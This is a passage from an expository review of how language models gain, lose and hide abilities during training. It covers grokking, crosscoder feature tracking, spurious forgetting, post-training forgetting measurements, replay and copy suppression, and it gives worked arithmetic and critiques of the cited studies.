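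One explanation is that memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general rule needs weights of about the same size however many examples it covers. Suppose memorising takes 0.5 units of weight size per example and the rule takes 600 units in total. With 2,000 examples, memorising takes 1,000 units, so weight decay favours the rule once the network has found it. With 800 examples, memorising takes only 400 units. The two take the same amount at 1,200 examples.

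Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed an account of this kind in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). It predicts that if a network has learned the rule and then continues training on too few examples, weight decay will push it back towards memorising. They found this reversal of grokking in their experiments and called it ungrokking. The networks still fitted the remaining examples, but their accuracy on new ones dropped from nearly perfect to low.

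This is the clearest case of lost support, since the change follows a deliberate cut in the data. The rule would still give the right answer to every example in the smaller set, but the cut makes those examples easier to memorise. The same mechanism could affect a language model if its developer repeats a small collection of documents late in training, but the arithmetic experiments do not show that it does. A language model's rules also usually apply to far more text than any one collection contains.

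Weight decay had the opposite effect in the experiments with handwritten characters. It preserved in-context learning, the more general method, which suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorising 1,600 labels. The effect of weight decay depends on which solution needs smaller weights on the given data, so no fixed setting always protects general solutions.

### Runs that waver between two grammatical rules

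Training text can also fit two rules equally well. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. One possible rule is to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. Another is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. They agree on this sentence but not on "The dog that can swim will bark":

- The first-auxiliary rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"
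- The main-clause rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

A model that has only seen questions on which the rules agree could learn either rule. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shikhar Murty and colleagues in which language models trained on such ambiguous data eventually switched to the rule based on sentence structure. This suggests a simple sequence in which models learn the rule based on word order first and the one based on structure later.

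In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Tian Qin and colleagues varied the mix of sentences in the training data and compared runs with different random starts. The mix affected which rule the models learned. With some intermediate mixes, runs on the same data learned different rules, and some kept fluctuating instead of settling on one.

Lost support cannot explain why a run changes its rule while the data mix stays the same. If both rules fit the training sentences about equally well, replacement by a better solution is also unlikely, which leaves competition between the rules. A single test late in such a run may be misleading, because a test of the next checkpoint could show the opposite result.

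### Matching internal features across checkpoints

All the language-model cases so far depend on tests designed in advance. Researchers can also look for changes inside the model. They often describe a network's activations as combinations of features, which are directions that respond to recognisable properties of the text, such as plural nouns. If they search for features separately at each checkpoint, they have no reliable way to match the features across checkpoints.

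A crosscoder is a second, smaller network that learns one list for several checkpoints. It works in three steps:

1. It takes the activations of all the checkpoints on the same text and combines them into one set of feature strengths, most of them zero.
2. It uses those strengths to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations, with a separate set of directions for each.
3. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising the use of many features at once.

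Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three models with about 1 billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. They used sentence pairs that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then compared the estimates across checkpoints:

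share at one checkpoint = |effect there| ÷ sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints.

The table gives some of the shares for Pythia after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
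| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

By the end of training, the "-ans" feature has less than 30% of the effect it had at 1 billion tokens. More generally, Bayazit and colleagues found that, among the most influential features, those that respond to particular word pieces or to nothing recognisable tend to lose their effect on agreement, while features for broader grammatical classes come to have more. OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period.

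The features for compound nouns and for people are exceptions, since they are fairly general but had much more effect at 4 billion tokens than at the end. The "man" feature nearly lost its effect and then regained it, which looks like forgetting and relearning inside the model. Most features with that pattern were harder to interpret, though, and often responded to punctuation or apparently random tokens.

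In BLOOM, some of the fading is better described as single-language features merging into shared ones. At 6 billion tokens, many influential features worked in only one language, such as one for the main verb in English. Later, more features covered several languages, including one for relative pronouns such as English "that" and Spanish "que". For some languages, the overlap with others on number agreement dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens, then rose by the 341-billion-token mark. Hindi and Arabic shared less with the others, perhaps because their agreement systems are more complex.

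*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Xuyang Ge and colleagues, 2025) also uses crosscoders to follow pretraining. It reports that most features start to form around a particular point in training, and that more complex features appear later. This agrees with the broad movement from simple to complex that Bayazit and colleagues found.

Pythia switched from word-piece features to grammatical ones while its accuracy on agreement was still rising from near chance to above 90%, which is consistent with a better solution replacing a worse one. The changes between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens are harder to classify, because accuracy on these tests had already levelled off. The new features may be about as useful for agreement as the old ones, or they may be better for other text that the tests don't cover.

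### Whether a faded feature could be a fault of the method

A faded feature has lost its estimated effect on one task in one layer. It may still respond to the same words, affect other predictions or have a counterpart in a layer that the researchers did not examine. The shares also ignore the direction of an effect. A feature that helps agreement at one checkpoint and harms it equally at the next has the same share at both, so some important changes may not appear in the shares.

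The crosscoder itself can create apparent changes. Because it has a limited number of features and a penalty on using many of them, it may describe several early features with one broader feature later, or divide one into several, making the model appear to change more than it did. This is a particular concern for very early checkpoints, whose activations are hard to describe with a few features. An "uninterpretable" early feature might reflect a poor description rather than a strange method of prediction.

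Bayazit and colleagues checked how well the crosscoders preserve the models' activations by replacing the real activations with reconstructed ones. This usually raised the loss by less than 0.2, including at early checkpoints, and by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were very far apart. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.2 lowers the probability of a typical token by about 18%. Errors of this size make complete failure unlikely, but individual features could still be wrong. Crosscoders trained on pairs of checkpoints instead of three at a time showed the same general trend.

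They also note that they estimate each feature's effect from gradients, which does not guarantee that the effect is causal, and that naming a feature involves some subjective judgement. The trend across many features is therefore more reliable than the history of any one of them. A better test of a single feature would measure its effect directly at every checkpoint, in several layers, and repeat the measurement with separately trained crosscoders. If the feature faded each time, the method would probably not be the cause, although the later weights might still store the information in another form.

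## Whether a lost ability is erased or only hidden

Accuracy falls the same way whether an ability is erased or only hidden, so researchers need further tests to tell the two apart. A developer can often bring back a hidden ability quickly, but has to teach an erased one again. The same question arises with unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular knowledge from a model.

### Four tests for knowledge that no longer shows

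| Test | If the ability returns | If it does not | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different prompt | The weights still store what the answer requires | Very little, because another prompt might work | The same prompt, given to a model that never learned the material |
| A probe trained on internal activations | The activations still carry information about the answer | This kind of probe cannot find the information in this layer | The same probe, trained on a model that never learned the material |
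| Brief retraining | Something left in the weights makes relearning fast | The model probably kept little that helps | Matched material that the model never learned |
| Switching off a component | The component was blocking the ability | Something else is blocking it, or it is gone | Switching off a random component of the same size |

These tests are better at finding hidden knowledge than at proving erasure. If a single prompt brings back many lost answers, that shows the model still stores them, as long as the prompt itself doesn't reveal the answers. But even if a hundred prompts fail, another might have worked. When a researcher tries many prompts, some will also score well on multiple-choice questions by luck, so the researcher should pick the best prompt using one set of questions and report its accuracy on another.

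A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the country a city is in, from a model's activations. It can succeed without relying on facts stored in the model, for example by learning from its own training data that certain spellings are common in Spanish place names. The same probe would then do just as well on a model that never learned about those cities, so researchers need to test it on such a model as a control. Even if the probe does rely on stored facts, its success doesn't show that the model can use them to answer a question.

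Retraining gives a number as well as a yes or no. Psychologists have used savings scores since the 19th century to measure how much faster people relearn something than they learned it. For a model,

savings = 1 − (steps to recover the lost material ÷ steps to learn matched new material).

If a model needs 10 steps to recover a set of facts and 100 steps to learn a matched set it has never seen, the savings score is 90%. If both take 100 steps, the score is zero. If the lost facts take 150 steps and the new ones take 100, the score is −50%, and something in the weights is slowing relearning.

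A score of 90% doesn't mean that the model kept 90% of the information. The score also depends heavily on how closely the lost facts match the new ones. If the lost facts are answers to ordinary questions and the new ones are in an unfamiliar format, the model may recover the lost facts faster only because it knows the format. Both sets should have the same format, length and difficulty, and for each set the model should start from the same weights and train at the same learning rate to the same accuracy.

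A stricter version of this test is to retrain the model on some of the lost facts and check whether it recovers the others. If the facts are unrelated, training on some can't teach the model the others, so any it recovers must already have been stored.

### Fine-tuning that leaves older abilities in place

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an early case that lost abilities are hidden rather than erased. They used small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. They wrote a counting program directly into the weights of some and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. They then fine-tuned the models on a related task.

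Suppose a model can count the letter "a" and is fine-tuned to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differ by a fixed amount, such as two more "b"s than "a"s, so the model can keep counting "a" and add two. It correctly answers five for a string with three "a"s and five "b"s, but it also answers five for a string with three "a"s and four "b"s. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper.

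Three of the four tests supported the idea that the old ability was hidden rather than erased. When the researchers removed a few weights or neurons, the models could do the old task again and lost the new one. A linear probe could still recover the answers expected from the original model. A few steps of further training on some of the original data also brought the old ability back. The researchers found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

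Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. This follows partly from their definition, which counts an ability as present if a linear readout at any layer gives the right answer. They also studied only fine-tuning with a learning rate well below that of pretraining, and stronger training might erase more.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on facts. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within about 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

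At each checkpoint, Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions for one pass and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the test half was still close to 100% after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96% at the end. The retrained model had to produce the whole answer, while the 10% figure required only the first token to be right, so easier scoring does not explain the difference. Almost all of the knowledge that seemed forgotten was therefore only hidden, an effect they call spurious forgetting.

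They explain the drop as a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The first 150 updates changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions, which suggests that these updates mostly undid that training. Freezing the lower layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried without old data reached at most 22%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that this alignment often covers only the first few tokens of an answer. A wrong first token could then spoil the whole answer even if the model still stores the fact.

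Some of the collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw when they taught a model about new people may likewise have been hiding.

### Facts that return without practice

Zheng and colleagues used old questions to bring the facts back. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where training on new facts alone first hid the old ones and then partly restored them.

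In one experiment, researchers pretrained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group's answers came from separate lists, so people in A might come from one set of cities and people in B from another. The researchers then trained the model on new people whose answers came only from B's lists. Recall of B's facts changed little. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both groups' lists, recall of both groups' facts declined slowly, without a collapse.

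Palit and colleagues explain the collapse and recovery with a small model of memory:

1. Questions about different people are worded alike, so the network represents them partly in the same way.
2. The new answers all come from one list. Early updates therefore push the representations of all people, old and new, in a common direction that favours that list.
3. This shift hides the facts about group A. Suppose the right city for someone in A has a score of 8 and the best city on the other list has a score of 5. If the shift adds 4 to every city on the other list, the model gives a wrong answer, although the right city still has the highest score on its own list.
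4. The network rescales its activations to a fixed size, a step called normalisation. As the common part grows, the part specific to each person shrinks. If the specific part has size 1 and the common part grows from 0 to 3, the specific part falls to about 32% of the total length.
5. Once the model has learned the new people individually, this shrinking makes its predictions about them worse. Training then reverses the shift, and many of A's answers return.

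Each update also changes the old facts individually by small amounts. These changes add up to the slow decline, which is closer to real erasure. In the small model, removing normalisation made the collapse permanent. In the transformer, subtracting the average change in scores across A's facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

The researchers repeated the test on OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, using real facts that the model already recalled correctly. When they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts did not recover. Their explanation is that the type of product helps to predict the manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful and training does not reverse it.

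They then removed the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix. This largely eliminated the collapse for invented people and restored most of the lost facts in the run with real products. Removing a random direction of the same size, which is the right control, made no difference. This version of the test that switches off a component is good evidence that most of those facts were hidden, although it covers only one pretrained model. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited one did at the same accuracy on the new ones.

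### What models lose in ordinary post-training

These experiments use training designed to cause forgetting, whereas Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) studied models that developers had released, in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training with the checkpoints they started from, on 12 public tests covering close to 100 subjects. They counted the questions each model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it, and separately those that went from wrong to right. A change in average accuracy shows only the difference between these two counts.

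Lucky guesses can look like forgotten knowledge, so the researchers subtracted an estimate of their effect. For questions with k options,

forgetting by chance = (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

The first factor is the share of questions that the model got right by guessing before the drop in accuracy. Suppose accuracy on questions with four options falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of answers change from right to wrong. The model had guessed about 6.7% of the questions correctly. Multiplying that by the new error rate of 30% gives 2%, and subtracting this from 10% gives a corrected figure of 8%. The paper gives about 6% for this case, which doesn't match its own formula.

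The correction is probably too small because it assumes that questions the model guessed correctly before are as likely as any others to be wrong afterwards. A model that still doesn't know an answer will guess wrong three times out of four. If a model had 70% accuracy, learned and forgot nothing, and guessed afresh each time, it would appear to forget 7.5% of the questions, but the formula would subtract only 3 percentage points.

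Real models often repeat their guesses, which reduces the problem. Intellect-2, which Harmon and colleagues think barely changed during its extra training, appeared to forget 1.3% of the questions and improve on 1.4%. Those figures give a rough idea of the noise in a strong model. Weaker models guess more often, so their noise is probably greater.

The table shows the corrected results for five models. The first four belong to the Qwen2.5 family and have 32 billion parameters, while OpenMath2 is based on Llama 3.1 and has 8 billion.

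| Model and training | All forgotten | "Culture" forgotten | "Knowledge" forgotten | Mathematics forgotten | Mathematics gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder: more pretraining, mainly on code | 6.4% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct: training to follow instructions | 6.7% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| QwQ: reasoning training from a base model | 5.4% | 15.7% | 13.2% | 1.5% | 22.5% |
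| s1.1: a little reasoning training after instruction tuning | 3.9% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 9.4% |
| OpenMath2: extensive training on mathematics | 28.8% | 49.9% | 33.8% | 17.1% | 6.9% |

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and usually lower in larger models. Instruction tuning and reasoning training improved mathematics but caused more losses in the culture and knowledge categories. Extensive training on a narrow subject caused some of the largest losses. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training did not reliably reduce forgetting.

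The category names are misleading, though. "Culture" consists of only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations. "Knowledge" includes object counting and reading comprehension as well as general facts. The results are therefore weak evidence that post-training makes models forget culture in general.

Some of the losses clearly came from the format of the answers. Models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside a program, where the scoring method could miss them, and some gave a number when the question asked for a letter. The coding models appeared to have forgotten a great deal when given a chat-style prompt, but much less when the prompt included a few solved examples. This is a positive result on the prompt test, and Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure may count as forgotten some knowledge that the model still has. Palit and colleagues cite similar evidence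 from Suhas Kotha and colleagues, who restored lost abilities by changing the prompt.

Gains are ambiguous in the same way as losses. Harmon and colleagues think that much of the improvement after instruction tuning comes from better access to knowledge the model already had. A model that begins to answer a question correctly after tuning may therefore be using knowledge that was previously hidden rather than something it has just learned.

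### Which examples a model forgets

Forgetting often follows a simple pattern across examples. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo on 85 tasks. After each task, they measured how much the model's loss had risen on each of about 142,000 pretraining documents. This gave them a table with one row per task and one column per document.

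In the simplest pattern, each entry, which is the amount a task raises the loss on a document, equals the task's strength multiplied by the document's vulnerability. If one task raises the loss by 0.1 on document P and 0.2 on document Q, a task that raises it by 0.3 on P must raise it by 0.6 on Q. One such pattern explained more than half of the variance in OLMo's forgetting, and a sum of three explained at least about 69%. Forgetting was less regular in the newer OLMo 2 models, where three patterns explained about 65%.

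The remaining variation depends on the task. For example, the model forgot less of the programming questions from Stack Overflow when it learned to summarise text, and more when it learned some paraphrasing tasks. But in the 1-billion-parameter model, similarity between the task and the document barely predicted forgetting. Correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value for similarity in words, in internal representations and even for gradient dot products.

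This is consistent with the rule that opposed gradients cause interference, because that rule covers small updates and fine-tuning makes many of them. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tracked the difference in log probability between a correct answer and its strongest rival, in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A linear model predicted the effects of small changes to the weights with correlations of at least 0.974 at their main learning rate, but five forecasts of forgetting based on it failed.

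In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which the researchers had checked the linear model. They could still set reliable upper limits on the risk of forgetting, but only for facts whose response to updates changed little during training compared with their safety margin. These limits held in all 112 test conditions.

Jin and Ren predicted which documents a model would forget by using its past forgetting rather than by comparing texts. After a new task, they measured the losses on only 30 documents and estimated the rest from the patterns in earlier tasks. Giving the documents most at risk more weight during later training reduced forgetting more than choosing documents at random. The patterns do not show whether the information was erased or only hidden, because a simple pattern could come from a common shift that hides many facts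 or from permanent damage to what the model learned from the same fragile documents.

*How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of similarity. The researchers took facts about 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog" or "love", and replaced the concepts' names with invented ones. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept together with 100 closely related ones, it gave the right answers an average probability of 57.5%, compared with 75.9% when the other 100 were unrelated. The model learned these concepts at the same time, whereas Jin and Ren measured damage to material learned earlier. The concepts also shared many relations, so similarity may have been easier to measure than it is between ordinary documents and tasks.

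Yao and colleagues also trained models on these concepts and then on unrelated biographies. Concepts that a model had learned more strongly tended to be the ones it forgot more. This may be partly an artefact, because they calculated

learning = score after learning − score before,

forgetting = score after learning − score at the end.

The score after learning appears in both formulas, so a concept for which it is unusually high will seem both well learned and badly forgotten. If the three scores varied independently and by the same amount across concepts, learning and forgetting would have a correlation of 0.5 even with no real link between them. Each score is also the model's raw score for the right answer, before conversion to a probability, so a fall in it alone cannot show whether the model has lost the information, or even whether the right answer has become less likely relative to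 other answers.

### Replay and the limits of capacity

Yao and colleagues tested replay, which mixes old material into new training. They taught GPT-2 Large recent real-world facts, then trained it on biographies and measured how many of the facts it could still recall. In some runs they chose the replayed concepts at random, and in others they chose concepts that relied on denser networks of connections inside the model, because the model tended to forget more about those.

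| Share of concepts replayed | Accuracy, random choice | Accuracy, choice by internal connections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | not applicable |
| 1% | 11.8% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Replaying a random 1% of the concepts raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so most of the benefit must have gone to facts the model did not practise again. This suggests that many facts depend on something shared, such as how the model responds to the question format. But the replay happened during the new training, so it could have prevented erasure rather than uncovered hidden knowledge. A test of whether the knowledge was only hidden would have to replay the concepts after that training.

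A model can also produce its own replay material. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had models generate text before fine-tuning, then penalised changes in their predictions on that text:

total loss = loss on new text + λ × KL divergence from the original model on replayed text.

A larger λ protects old predictions more strongly. With this penalty, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with almost no loss on general knowledge tests. The penalty worked equally well with text from another model's training data. Ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn a new kind of text.

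The Llama model had already been post-trained as an assistant, but when researchers gave it only a start-of-text marker, it generated text that looked like pretraining data, including a scientific title, an article about Cinderella and computer code. Here too, changing the prompt showed that the model could still continue general text, an ability that its usual assistant style had hidden but not erased.

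Replay has limits when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would give a model with 6 million parameters room for 12 to 24 million bits. They trained models of this size first mainly on English text and then on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not. Increasing the penalty protected the second model's English only at the expense of its Spanish.

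This is the best evidence here for erasure, although it is indirect. Hidden information takes up capacity too, so a full model can't keep everything it knew and also store a large amount of new information. But Marek and colleagues measured only predictions, and did not test whether any particular English knowledge could still be recovered. Their results show that limited capacity rarely explains all of the forgetting. Without replay, even models with spare capacity forgot, and replay usually reduced forgetting more than using a larger model did.

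Lower learning rates during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, but they required proportionally more steps to learn the new material, and very low rates brought little further benefit. With replay, the models could train faster without forgetting much. Palit and colleagues found that a higher learning rate deepened the temporary collapse in their experiments, so high learning rates may also hide some of the abilities they seem to erase.

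### Components that lower a prediction each time the model runs

A model can also contain a component that lowers certain predictions as part of its normal operation. Callum McDougall and colleagues described one in GPT-2 small in *Copy Suppression* (2023). It is an attention head in the second-to-last layer, and works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers start to predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
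2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers the word's score.

After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network predict "love" again. A later attention head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, called copy suppression, accounts for, by one estimate, about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

The head makes "love" less likely every time the finished model processes such a text, so switching it off makes "love" more likely. This doesn't mean that the model predicted "love" earlier in training and later stopped. Only comparing checkpoints on the same text can reveal that kind of suppression.

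The two can occur together, because the head forms during training. Suppose an early checkpoint gives a repeated word a probability of 15%, and a later one gives it 5%. If switching off the head in the later checkpoint restores the probability to about 15%, and switching off other heads does not, the new head probably caused the decline. The model can still make the old prediction, but the head now counteracts it.

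*Copying Before Suppression* measured a dip in Pythia's accuracy on the task with Mary and John, and that dip would fit this order of events. A model that has learned to repeat names but not yet to suppress the repetition would tend to choose John, the wrong answer. Its accuracy would recover as the suppressing components formed.
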